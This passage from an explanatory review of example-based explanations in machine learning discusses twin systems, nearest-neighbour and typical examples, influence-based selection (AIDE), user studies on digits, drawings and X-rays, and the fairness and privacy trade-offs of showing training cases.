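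Reporting the system's decisions also has a drawback, because a model with fixed weights makes the same prediction for everyone with the same features. Iliana would have learned that the model predicted reoffending for all ten identical people, although four of them did not reoffend.

Dodge also objects that distance has little meaning, because a small difference can change the decision near the decision boundary but not far from it. Distance means even less when features are missing. Suppose three past customers differ from a driver in mileage and alcohol consumption, by 2 and 2 units for the first customer, 4 and 1 for the second, and 1 and 5 for the third. The first customer is nearest when both features are counted. If the insurer records only mileage, the third becomes nearest, despite differing most from the driver in alcohol consumption.

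Leake acknowledges this difficulty but points out that researchers have found good features for many tasks, and that a system can explain why it considers two cases similar. Such an explanation would help Sarah if the insurer had given too much weight to her mileage, but not if the problem was a fact the insurer never recorded.

Another approach is to ask people which cases they consider comparable. In *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), ten annotators per community judged whether the people in 500 pairs of COMPAS defendants were "similarly situated", meaning comparable enough that very different risk scores would be unfair. In a second study, 30 Black and 30 white respondents each judged, for 200 pairs, whether the gap between the two scores was acceptable. A search based on such judgements might find cases that people accept as comparable, but the model may not treat those cases alike.

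### Soundness and the four variants

Dodge next objects that a single past case is weak evidence for the strong claim that the system is fit to make decisions about people. Dodge adds that a past case describes the context of a decision without justifying it, and usually gives no information about where the decision boundary lies. This last point applies mostly to same-outcome cases. The nearest unlike neighbour in the loan files, B, shows that the boundary lies somewhere between B and the applicant.

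The deeper problem is soundness, the extent to which everything in an explanation is true of the system. An explanation can be sound but incomplete, for example if it correctly gives one of five reasons. Explaining a decision with a past case is sound for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which decides using similar past cases. For other models, it may suggest a method that the model doesn't use.

If the ten people identical to Iliana were deleted from the training data, a nearest-neighbour classifier would have to compare her with other people, and its answer could easily change. The logistic regression would lose only ten of 4,222 people, so its weights would barely change and its prediction would probably stay the same. Iliana would therefore be wrong to conclude that those ten people were the reason for the model's prediction.

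Leake replies that a past case can serve different purposes. If similar problems have similar solutions, an accurate past case gives some assurance that the answer is right, even if it reveals nothing about how the system reached it. A reader who knows the subject can also use the case to judge the answer. The reader can learn about the system itself only if the program selected the case using the same factors as the model. Leake therefore distinguishes four variants.

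| Variant | Program selects the case by the model's own factors | Reader learns why the case is relevant | What a refused applicant might receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | no | no | The file of a customer with similar income and debt |
| Coupled | yes | no | The file of a customer who resembles the applicant in what affected the refusal |
| Relevance explained | no | yes | A similar file, with the reasons the bank considers it similar |
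| Coupled and explained | yes | yes | A file that matches on what affected the refusal, with those factors named |

According to Leake, any of the four variants can support trust in an answer, but only the two coupled variants can support trust in a system. But an applicant can't tell the basic variant from the coupled one, since both consist only of a customer's file. The applicant may therefore trust the system because of a file unrelated to how the system works. The fully explained variant avoids this if the bank gives the factors correctly.

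### How twin systems choose a case

Twin systems are the main attempt to link past cases to an opaque model. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, define a twin system as a neural network and a case-based system that run separately on the same data. The network makes the prediction. A program then works out how much weight the network gave each feature, and the case-based system uses those weights to find the nearest past cases. An early example was Nugent and Cunningham's program, which found local weights by slightly altering the query case.

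Later versions compare the workings of the network rather than the original features. A network passes information through artificial neurons, each of which has an activation, a number that shows how strongly it responds to a case. Many methods search for past cases with similar activations. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, instead use contributions. The contribution of neuron j to the predicted class k is

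contribution = aⱼ × wⱼₖ

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to that class. A neuron may respond strongly to a case but have almost no effect on the decision, and this calculation reduces its influence on the search.

Suppose that a network has two neurons, with connection weights of 1 and 0.1 to the class "refuse".

| | Activations | Distance from query by activation | Contributions | Distance from query by contribution |
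|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query case | 3 and 1 | | 3 and 0.1 | |
| Case G | 3 and 5 | 4.0 | 3 and 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Case H | 1 and 1 | 2.0 | 1 and 0.1 | 2.0 |

H is nearer to the query case when distance is measured by neuron activations, but it matches the query on a neuron that hardly affects the decision and differs on the one that matters. G is nearer when distance is measured by each neuron's contribution to the decision, and it is the better guide to why the network refused the applicant.

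Such a search could also have changed who counted as similar to Iliana. Adjusting the reoffending data reduced the weight for being African American from 0.177 to −0.036, so race had almost no effect on the second model. The exact-match search separated people with the same record but different races, whereas a twin would treat them as nearly the same, so the explanation would have more people to draw on.

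A good twin can also show where a mistake came from. Keane and Kenny describe a network that read a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images were zeros that looked very much like sixes, so the network's answer made sense given the examples it had learned from.

Twins make past cases sounder explanations but leave some of Dodge's objections unanswered. G's case shows that the network treated two people alike for similar reasons, but not that G caused the decision or that the reasons were good. The match also depends on how the weights are calculated, which an applicant can't check by looking at G's file. Even if a twin found ten defendants whom the model treated exactly as it treated Iliana, some would probably have reoffended and others not.

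### When the neighbours disagree

Dodge considers an explanation self-refuting when most of the neighbours' outcomes contradict the prediction. This is a serious defect if the explanation is meant to persuade, but the disagreement may be the most useful part for a judge deciding how far to rely on the prediction. A program that showed only a well-matched person who reoffended would hide that four of the ten did not.

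The reoffending experiment gives some support to this view. Where a change of race would have changed the prediction, the original model's average confidence was only 52%, so these defendants were very close to the decision boundary. People rated these predictions as less fair. The drop was larger with the case-based style than with the input-influence style, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Some of the low ratings for the case-based style may therefore have come from people correctly noticing doubtful predictions.

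How informative a mixed group is depends on its size. For a case where the model predicts reoffending, the table gives a 95% Wilson interval for the true reoffending rate among people with the same features.

| Identical people who reoffended | Plausible true rate | What a judge could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | The prediction has little support either way |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% | The prediction is probably the better guess, but will often be wrong |
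| 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% | The contradiction may be due to chance |
| 40 of 100 | 31% to 50% | The model probably makes the wrong prediction for this group |

Even if the true rate is 60%, four or fewer people in a group of ten will reoffend about one time in six, so the model may be right to rely on the pattern in the rest of the data. If 40 out of 100 reoffend, the model has more likely missed something about this combination of features. A judge who is given only the percentage, or only one case, can't tell these situations apart.

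A group can also be mixed because the system made different decisions about similar people, which raises a question of equal treatment. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) describes a simple way to check this by finding pairs of very similar people and seeing whether their outcomes are similar too. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a version of this check into a dashboard for a system that suggests job vacancies. The program calculates each candidate's consistency, which is the share of their nearest neighbours who received the same recommendation. If seven of ten did, the candidate's consistency is 70%.

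Thirty-five human resources employees and 35 job seekers tried the dashboard, which also included three other measures of fairness. Most people correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, but the median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was only 43% after the tasks, compared with 40% before them. People's sense of how well they understood the dashboard reflected their existing familiarity with such measures rather than their test scores.

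Low consistency does not prove unfairness, because any system that answers yes or no must give different answers to some people who are almost the same, as the bank did with E and B in the loan files. A reviewer can use a low figure to decide where to look, but must still check whether the differences between individual files justify the different decisions.

An explanation that makes a system seem fair does not necessarily lead to fairer decisions. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) measured people's decisions in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles were built from COMPAS data. The participants decided without help, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a graphic about the AI's possible ethnic bias. The graphic used simulated bias figures and no past cases. With the graphic,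 people showed less sex and ethnic bias than when they decided without help, but only marginally less than with the balanced recommendations alone. A similar experiment could test whether people treat defendants more equally after seeing the outcomes of identical defendants.

### The people in the files

Finally, Dodge objects that case-based explanation requires access to the training data and permission to show them. Even without a name, a record of someone's sex, age and location may identify them. Leake agrees that researchers have paid little attention to privacy, but notes that other explanations can also reveal information, such as a company's trade secrets.

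Showing real records can expose much of the training set, as well as letting one customer recognise another. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, studied explanations that show the training records with the most influence on a prediction. These are not always the nearest neighbours, but they are real people's records. At first, the researchers kept retrieving the same few unusual records, so they designed an algorithm that chose new queries to avoid records it had already found. For data with many features, they recovered almost the entire training set.

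People from minority groups were at particular risk, because unusual records tend to have more influence on a model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that examples drawn mainly from the majority may also be uninformative for them, and that opposite-outcome examples can be unfair if they repeatedly require minority applicants to take on majority characteristics. Adding more minority cases to the archive would improve the matches but also expose more of those people's records.

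In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) review 57 articles on the conflict between explanation and privacy, and also warn that showing real records can breach privacy. Reporting totals, as in Iliana's explanation, reveals less than showing a file but isn't completely safe. If all ten identical people had reoffended, anyone who knew that a neighbour was one of them would know that the neighbour had reoffended. Verheyden and colleagues showed only group results and hid those for very small groups. This protected the candidates but prevented anyone from comparing two individual files.

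In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss summary of the case, a Vienna court held that the customer should receive several kinds of information, including a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after the assessment. The list would have let the customer compare the result with past cases.

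The court referred the dispute to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that court's judgment, explains that the customer is entitled to an explanation clear enough for them to understand and challenge the decision. The judges suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the sensitivity style that people preferred to past cases in the insurance and loan experiment, and it doesn't require anyone else's record. If a company believes that the information it must provide includes other people's protected data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

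## Drawings, digits, butterflies and X-rays: examples of one answer or of both

The people who read about Claire had to compare two lists of facts to see how closely she resembled Sarah. People can see a resemblance between images at a glance. Several researchers have used drawings, digits and photographs to test how examples affect people's judgement of a system. In these experiments, the outcome is a label such as "avocado" or "pneumonia", and the past cases are labelled images from the system's training data.

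### A failed avocado

In QuickDraw, an online game run by Google, the player draws a given object and a neural network tries to guess what it is. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested two kinds of example on 1,150 players. Normative examples were other people's drawings of the object the player was trying to draw. Comparative examples were similar drawings of other objects. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), someone who had drawn an avocado might see more avocados (normative) or pears and potatoes (comparative).

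When the network failed to recognise a drawing, players who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve players' opinions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* reports that neither kind had an effect when the network guessed correctly.

Later summaries disagree about whether the comparative examples improved people's sense of understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, credits both normative and comparative examples with doing so, while *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* credits only the normative ones. The survey also reports that the two kinds affected different beliefs that make up trust, so the word "trust" alone may hide part of the result.

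Cai and colleagues suggest that comparative examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people. Suppose a player draws half an avocado with a large round stone, and the network responds with drawings of potatoes. None of the potatoes has a stone, so the player can see that the network missed an obvious clue. If the player sees other avocados instead, most of them whole, the player's drawing looks unusual and the failure seems partly the player's fault.

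The second reaction is more favourable to the network but not necessarily more accurate. A page of good avocados shows only that the training data contained some. The potatoes are closer to what went wrong, so a player who thinks less of the network after seeing them may have learned something true. The ratings measured how well players felt they understood the network, not whether either kind of example would have helped them predict which drawing it would recognise next.

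The names of the two kinds can also mislead. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, calls the comparative examples counterfactual. That makes sense if we start from the object the player meant to draw, but the roles are reversed if we start from the network's decision. When the network mistakes an avocado for a pear, a pear is a same-outcome case and an avocado is an opposite-outcome case. The players responded better to examples of the answer they already knew was right, so we can't cite this experiment as evidence that people prefer same-outcome cases.

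### Errors that look less wrong

People who read handwritten digits know the right answer almost as surely as the QuickDraw players, who knew it because they had chosen what to draw. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, asked people in three experiments to judge a neural network's readings of such digits. Some participants saw only the digit and the network's answer, while others also saw the nearest training images, selected by a twin system. The share of wrong answers ranged from 3% to 60%.

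The examples changed how people judged errors but not how they judged correct answers. People still recognised the errors as errors, but rated them as less incorrect than people who saw no examples did. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), which covers two experiments with 349 participants, has the same result for both. (MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits.)

The network that classified a 6 as a 0 shows why this might happen. Someone who sees zeros that look like sixes among its training images can understand the mistake, but that shouldn't make the answer more correct, since the digit is still a 6. Participants could use the separate reasonableness rating to record that an error was understandable, but their sympathy for the network apparently affected their correctness ratings too.

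The examples did not, however, increase trust, which fell as errors became more common. Kenny and colleagues report that this fall began at an error rate of about 3%, or one error in about 33 answers, while *Play MNIST For Me!* puts the start above 4%. In the blood-alcohol experiment, average trust stayed above the midpoint of the scale even though about half of the predictions were wrong. This is probably because anyone can see when a program misreads a digit, but few people can work out a stranger's blood alcohol level.

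In these experiments, nearest examples made individual mistakes look milder but did not win back lost trust.

### Pointing to part of the picture

A photograph contains much more than a digit does, so a person shown a whole photograph as an explanation may not know which part matters. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) describes a program that draws a box around the most influential part of the query image and another around the matching part of a training image. In one example, the network labels a zebra as a fence. The boxes surround blue background and grass, so the viewer can see that the network has learned to associate fences with their surroundings.

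They then asked 163 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how correct the network's labels were for 24 misclassified photographs. Everyone saw half of the photographs with boxes and half without, with the halves swapped between two groups. They also included eight correctly labelled photographs to check that people were paying attention.

The evidence that boxes made a difference is weak. The main result compares average ratings of 1.93 and 1.77, but both are for photographs with boxes. They come from different halves of the material, and people generally rated one half as more correct than the other, so the difference reflects the photographs rather than the boxes.

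A second result does come from comparing the same photographs with and without boxes, for four ambiguous images in one half of the material. Kenny, Delaney and Keane singled out these four after seeing the ratings. People rated the wrong labels 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without (p = 0.036 one-tailed, or about 0.07 two-tailed). One ambiguous photograph showed a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". One box marked the lemon in that photograph, and another marked the pulp of a lemon in a training image.

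A higher rating seems fair for the pot pie because the picture does contain a lemon. Kenny, Delaney and Keane conclude that highlighting gives people a better sense of how correct such labels are. They also recognise the ethical worry that it could make a wrong label look less wrong. All participants saw a training image for every photograph, so we can't determine the effect of the training images alone from this experiment.

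### Digits that people cannot read

Examples that make a mistake seem less wrong do little harm if people can see the mistake for themselves. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, compared ordinary digits with digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Their 96 participants were native English speakers in the United States, Britain and Ireland. Each saw 21 digits from each script, with the network's answer for each digit and the three training images nearest to that digit. Nine of the 21 answers were wrong. Before each set, participants saw a typical image of every digit with its name.

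| | Ordinary digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that people identified as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors that people identified as errors | 77% | 43% |
| How correct people rated the errors (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| How helpful people rated the examples for errors (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

People spotted fewer than half of the errors in Kannada, yet found the examples for those errors about as helpful as they did for ordinary digits. They spent about 15 seconds on errors in either script, and their trust in the system did not differ significantly. So a designer could not have told from these measures that people were missing most of the Kannada errors.

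The percentages appear to leave out judgements at the middle of the scale. The 96 participants each judged 12 correct Kannada answers, for a total of 1,152 judgements, but the 90% is a share of only 1,097. If the same applies to errors, participants accepted 57% of the wrong answers when they did not choose the middle of the scale.

Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script. Their experiment can't establish this, because it had no comparison group without examples. It does show that nearest examples were far from enough. Someone who doesn't know how much a Kannada digit can vary can't tell whether a small difference between two images reflects handwriting or a different digit.

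### Teaching a system what looks alike

The digits were nearest by the network's own measure of similarity, which may not match what people see. A network can separate butterflies from moths using patterns that people don't notice, so it may treat two insects as similar when they look nothing alike to a human. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained networks on human judgements of similarity as well as the correct labels.

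To collect these judgements, they showed people a reference image and two others, and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. For butterflies and moths, 80 people each answered 50 questions, which gave 4,000 judgements. For chest X-rays, which people find more tiring to compare, 100 people each answered 20.

During training, a network adjusts itself to reduce a number called the loss. Here the loss has two parts:

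loss = λ Σ [ −log p ] + (1 − λ) Σ max( d(r, s) − d(r, t) + 1, 0 )

In the first part, p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so this part shrinks as the network gets better at classifying. In the second part, r is the reference image, s is the image people judged more similar to it, and t is the other image. The distance d is the Euclidean distance between the network's internal descriptions of two images. If s is at a distance of 2.0 from r and t is at 2.4, this judgement adds 2.0 − 2.4 + 1 = 0.6 to the second sum. The network can reduce that to zero by moving t to a distance of at least 3.0. With λ at 0.5, as in the main experiments, the two parts have equal weights.

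Training one network on both tasks is important for a sound explanation. A designer could instead leave the classifier unchanged and use a second network, trained only on human judgements, to find a lookalike. But the lookalike would support an answer that the classifier had reached in some other way, which Liu and colleagues call persuasion rather than justification.

### The nearest example of each answer

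Liu and colleagues then tested whether the learned measure selects better examples. Participants saw an image and two labelled examples, one from each class, and decided which class the image belonged to. They did not see the system's answer. The natural strategy is to pick the label of the example that looks more like the image.

The program chose the examples in one of three ways. In what Liu and colleagues call neutral support, it showed the nearest example of each class. In persuasive support, it showed the nearest example of the predicted class and the farthest example of the other class. As a baseline, it picked one example of each class at random. The first two methods each used either the learned measure or one from an ordinary classifier.

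| How the program chose the two examples | Accuracy on butterflies and moths | Accuracy on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest of each class, ordinary measure | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest of each class, learned measure | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Nearest and farthest, ordinary measure | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Nearest and farthest, learned measure | 97.8% | 90.0% |

With the ordinary measure, people who saw the nearest butterfly and the nearest moth did worse than people who saw a random pair. The ordinary classifier told butterflies from moths correctly 97.5% of the time, but its measure of similarity misled people. For X-rays, the nearest examples by this measure were no better than random ones.

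The learned measure raised accuracy above the random baseline by 17.8 percentage points for insects and by 13.2 for X-rays. The participants had no medical training, only instructions and a quiz on how to look at a chest X-ray. A radiologist knows which features matter and might use the same examples differently.

There was no group without examples here either, so we don't know how much the learned examples help compared with having none.

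It is also unclear why the learned measure worked so well. In a separate test, people saw two examples of the right class, one selected by each measure, and chose the one that looked more like the query image. They chose the learned measure's example only 53% of the time for insects and 52% for X-rays, and the X-ray figure was not significantly different from half. So the two measures' examples of the right class looked almost equally similar to the query image. Most of the improvement probably came from the examples of the wrong class, which people had to be able to reject.

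Another comparison in the table is consistent with this. With the ordinary measure, replacing the nearest example of the other class with the farthest one raised accuracy on insects from 60.5% to 79.5%, while the selection of the first example stayed the same.

People sometimes judged an image from the wrong class to be more similar to the reference than one from the right class. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of their learned measure without these judgements. They tested it on a simulated person, a program that compared drawings of two fictional insects by a weighted distance over four features. In one setting, leaving out the judgements raised the simulated person's accuracy with neutral support from 88.0% to 94.9%. The ordinary measure gave 89.7%, slightly better than the learned measure trained on all the judgements.

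The benefit came from what the simulated person found similar, not from filtering giving the network the labels again. When the researchers trained one version on artificial judgements derived only from the labels, accuracy fell to 72.3%. Another version, trained only on judgements in which both candidate images belonged to the same class, reached 96.0%, even though such judgements contain no information about the labels.

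Filtering still has a drawback that these figures don't reflect. It removes judgements in which appearance is deceptive, such as when people take a moth for a butterfly. A measure trained without these judgements may place such a moth far from the butterflies it resembles, so the program may not show it to the person who most needs a warning about it.

### A distant example of the other answer

Persuasive support produced the highest accuracy in both tasks, but Liu and colleagues do not recommend it. They used it to test their measure, and warn that in practice it would probably cause over-reliance and may be unethical.

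In the loan files, the nearest refusal, A, was at a distance of 0.22 from the applicant. The nearest approval, B, was at 0.50, and the farthest approval, D, was at 5.00. Approval looks nearly as appropriate as refusal when a loan officer compares the applicant with A and B, but refusal looks obvious when the comparison is with A and D, even though the applicant is the same.

The same selection removes a useful warning. Suppose a system predicts that two chest X-rays are normal, one by a wide margin and the other narrowly. The distances below are invented.

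| | Clear X-ray | Borderline X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest normal example | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Distance to the nearest pneumonia example | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the farthest pneumonia example | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Lead of "normal" with the nearest pneumonia example | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Lead of "normal" with the farthest pneumonia example | 6.0 | 5.0 |

With the nearest examples, a reader can see that the second X-ray is borderline and deserves a closer look, but with the distant example, both X-rays look clearly normal. If the second patient does have pneumonia, the reader will compare a mild case with a healthy chest that resembles it and a pneumonia case that looks nothing like it, and will probably send the patient home. Liu and colleagues point out that when the system is wrong, the method that uses the distant example shows the nearest example of the wrong class and the farthest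 example of the right one.

Accuracy still rises because the system is usually right. The ordinary classifier for X-rays was correct 97.3% of the time. Suppose the examples lead people to the system's answer 92% of the time, whether or not it is right. Their accuracy would be

0.92 × 0.973 + 0.08 × 0.027 ≈ 0.90

which matches the 90.0% that people achieved. The result is therefore compatible with an over-reliance of 92%. It is also compatible with people noticing every error, since errors were too rare to affect the total much. For insects, the test set was a fifth of 200 images, or 40, and 97.5% of 40 is 39. The ordinary classifier thus made a single mistake, which is far too few to learn how people respond to its mistakes.

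Neutral support also has weaknesses. Liu and colleagues note that when an image lies very close to the decision boundary, it and both examples may look too alike to tell apart, and that more distant examples could make the relevant difference easier to see. A distant example can therefore be useful, but it becomes a trick when the program shows a near example of the answer it favours and a distant one of the alternative. Showing a typical example of each class, or a distant one of each, would treat the two answers alike. The farthest example of a class may be an outlier, though, and a reader who sees only that example of pneumonia will get a distorted idea of what it usually looks like.

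The second image may even change how people see the first. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) describes a dispute in psychology about whether similarity is a distance. Amos Tversky objected in 1977 that people's similarity judgements depend on context and are asymmetric. For example, people may find an odd-looking moth more like a typical moth than the typical moth is like the odd one. A Euclidean distance is the same in both directions. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can match human judgements very well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context.

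The measure that Liu and colleagues trained has no such adjustment. If context matters, a healthy chest X-ray may look more like the patient's beside a severe case of pneumonia than beside a mild one. Showing the severe case would then strengthen the system's answer of "healthy" in two ways, by replacing a pneumonia case that resembles the patient's X-ray and by making the healthy X-ray look more similar to it. Their experiment did not test for the second effect.

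### Typical digits instead of near ones

Ford and Keane used Kannada digits again in their 2025 paper, *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*. All the examples came from the class the network predicted, but one group of participants saw typical members of that class instead of those nearest to the query image.

To find typical members, their program first identifies, for each digit, the parts of the image that matter most to the network. It then makes a prototype of the digit by taking the median value of every pixel across the digit's training images, and gives each training image a score:

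score = Σᵢ ‖ Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P) ‖²

N is the training image and P is the prototype. Mᵢ is a mask that keeps the pixels in the i-th important part and sets the rest to zero, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The score adds up the squared differences that remain. A low score means the image looks like the prototype in the important parts, and the program shows the three images with the lowest scores.

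This formula does not include the query image. Unless the program first narrows the search to images near the query, everyone whose digit the network classifies as a 4 will see the same three fours. Those fours would then be closer to an illustration of what a 4 looks like than to past cases chosen for that person's digit.

This may be why typical examples help people spot errors. Suppose the network reads a Kannada 7 as a 4. The fours nearest to it will tend to be untidy ones that resemble the 7, so the error will look plausible. Three typical fours make it easier to see that the 7 doesn't belong with them.

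The 98 participants judged 36 answers, half of them wrong.

| | Nearest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the query image | 4.92 | 6.87 |
| Average distance from the prototype | 5.55 | 4.14 |
| How correct people rated the errors (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| How correct people rated the correct answers (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Judgements that were right | 65% | 70% |
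| Judgements that were wrong | 21% | 17% |
| Time per image | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Typical examples made people more sceptical of errors and left their opinion of correct answers almost unchanged. No one found this pattern in the blood-alcohol experiment, where it would have justified the lower ratings for counterexamples. Here it appeared even though people saw no examples of another class. The improvement was modest, but people also decided faster.

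This may not carry over to other kinds of image. The digits were clean and centred, so a median of their pixels still looks like a digit. Each class in the butterfly experiment contained two species, and the median of many photographs of both would probably be a blur. The typical examples were also farther from the query image, which would be a drawback for anyone who wants evidence that the system treats similar cases alike.

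Participants did not notice the benefit. Their trust, satisfaction and ratings of the examples' helpfulness did not differ significantly between the groups. Ford and Keane see this as a possible advantage, because people were better at judging the answers without coming to trust the system more. Both groups rated the examples above 4.3 for helpfulness when the network was right and below 3.3 when it was wrong, although they needed the most help with the errors.

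## Sets of training examples: all alike or deliberately varied

The people who checked Kannada digits saw three training images each time. In the nearest-neighbour version, the program chose each image only for its closeness to the query, so all three could be nearly identical. A designer who shows several examples must also decide how much they should differ from one another.

Nearest neighbours tend to be alike because the distance between two past cases can't exceed the sum of their distances from the query case. In the loan files, A is 0.22 from the applicant and E is 0.36, so they can be at most 0.58 apart, and they are 0.45 apart. A large archive would contain much closer matches, so the applicant might receive five files that differ only by a few hundred in income.

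*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a spam filter. The query is a text message about a secret admirer who wants to make contact. The four training messages with the most influence on the filter's answer are nearly the same text with different phone numbers. A person learns little more from reading all four than from reading one.

Showing several matching examples is sometimes useful. People learned more about the prediction for Iliana from ten identical defendants than they would have from one. But that explanation included every match, whatever the outcome. If a program picks examples because they support its answer, four that agree are not four independent pieces of evidence.

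### How AIDE measures influence

AIDE is a method for choosing training examples to explain a classifier's prediction. It starts from influence, which is the change in the loss on the query case if one training example were missing:

influence = loss without the example − loss with the example

Suppose the filter gives "spam" a probability of 95%, but would give it 90% without a certain training message. With the loss as −log p, the loss is 0.051 with the message and 0.105 without it, so the message has an influence of 0.054. Messages with positive influence support the prediction, and those with negative influence oppose it.

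Calculating this exactly would require retraining the filter once for every training message. Nematov and colleagues use a standard approximation instead:

I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is the training example and q is the query case. The gradient g lists how much a small change in each of the model's weights would change the loss on an example. The matrix H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained model. Its inverse accounts for how strongly the other training examples limit changes to the weights.

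This formula explains the repeated messages. Two texts that differ only in a phone number have almost the same gradient and therefore almost the same influence, so if one is at the top of the list, the other will be too.

Choosing examples by influence rather than similarity can also let outliers dominate, because examples that the model fits badly get more influence, as Poché and colleagues note. A mislabelled message may then appear in the explanations of many unrelated predictions. Nematov and colleagues found that one rival method gave identical explanations for dissimilar messages.

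### Supporting and opposing examples

AIDE sorts training examples into four groups, by whether their influence is positive or negative and whether their label matches the prediction. For a message that the filter classifies as spam, the groups are as follows.

| Group | Influence | Label | What the examples suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | positive | spam | It is spam, because it looks like these |
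| Support by contrast | positive | not spam | It is spam, because ordinary messages look like these instead |
| Oppose | negative | not spam | It may be ordinary, because it looks like these |
| Oppose by contrast | negative | spam | It may be ordinary, because spam looks like these instead |

An opposite-outcome case can therefore strengthen or weaken a prediction. The program chose the blood-alcohol counterexamples by similarity alone, so they could have had either effect.

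Within each group, the program keeps only examples with extreme influence scores, meaning those more than three interquartile ranges above the upper quartile or below the lower quartile. If the middle half of the scores ran from −1 to 1, only examples scoring above 7 or below −7 would remain.

The program then looks for the set E with the highest total:

Σ ( 0.2 × |influence| + 0.8 × proximity ) + 0.5 × D(E)

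Proximity is the example's similarity to the query case, and D(E) is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of examples in the set. The program saves time by building the set greedily, each time adding the example that raises the total most.

Suppose it has already chosen one secret-admirer message and needs another example. The values below are invented, and influence ranges from 0 to 1.

| | Near-duplicate | Message from a dating service |
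|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Proximity to the query | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Similarity to the first example | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Score for influence and proximity | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Score for diversity | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The near-duplicate still scores higher, because each example can get up to 0.8 for its closeness to the query, while diversity can add at most 0.5 for the whole set. Nematov and colleagues also set a similarity threshold that stops the program from choosing several nearly identical examples, and in a case like this one the threshold would change the selection. They found that the exact weight on diversity mattered little as long as it wasn't zero. For the real secret-admirer message, AIDE selected one near-duplicate and one dating-service message, plus two ordinary messages for contrast.

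### Choosing examples for a purpose

The groups AIDE shows depend on what the person wants to do. If they think the prediction is correct and want to understand it, AIDE shows the two supporting groups. For an ambiguous prediction, it shows the "support" and "oppose" groups, and for a wrong one it shows all four.

The network wrongly labelled one photograph of a fish as a dog. The dogs in the supporting examples and the fish in the opposing examples all appeared with people, but the fish in the "support by contrast" examples did not. This suggested that the network associated people with dogs. Nematov and colleagues then found other photographs of fish with people that the network had also labelled as dogs. A row of similar dog photographs might have been enough to raise suspicion of the problem, but the fish without people made it easier to see.

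This scheme is weak because a reviewer often needs the explanation to find out whether the prediction is correct. A loan officer who wrongly believes a refusal is sound would ask for the explanation meant for correct predictions and see only evidence for the refusal. When the officer doesn't know whether the prediction is correct, it would be safer to show the groups of examples meant for ambiguous predictions.

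Thirty-three unpaid volunteers rated AIDE's explanations of three predictions about photographs of dogs and fish: one correct, one wrong and one ambiguous. Sixteen described themselves as experts or advanced in machine learning, and 17 as intermediate or beginners. Each cell gives the share of the more experienced group who agreed, then the share of the less experienced group.

| Statement | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction | Ambiguous prediction |
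|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation helped me understand the prediction | 88%, 87% | 88%, 67% | 69%, 73% |
| "Support" was useful | 100%, 93% | 88%, 80% | 88%, 80% |
| "Support by contrast" was useful | 75%, 67% | 81%, 66% | not shown |
| "Oppose" was useful | not shown | 63%, 80% | 60%, 73% |
| "Oppose by contrast" was useful | not shown | 63%, 66% | not shown |

Most people found every group useful, but they rated the plain supporting examples highest. The less experienced participants got less from the explanation of the wrong prediction, perhaps because they had to make sense of four groups. But the study used only one photograph for each purpose, so that particular picture could also be the reason.

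Nematov and colleagues report that everyone thought the contrast between groups had improved their understanding, but the detailed answers include at least one person who did not agree.

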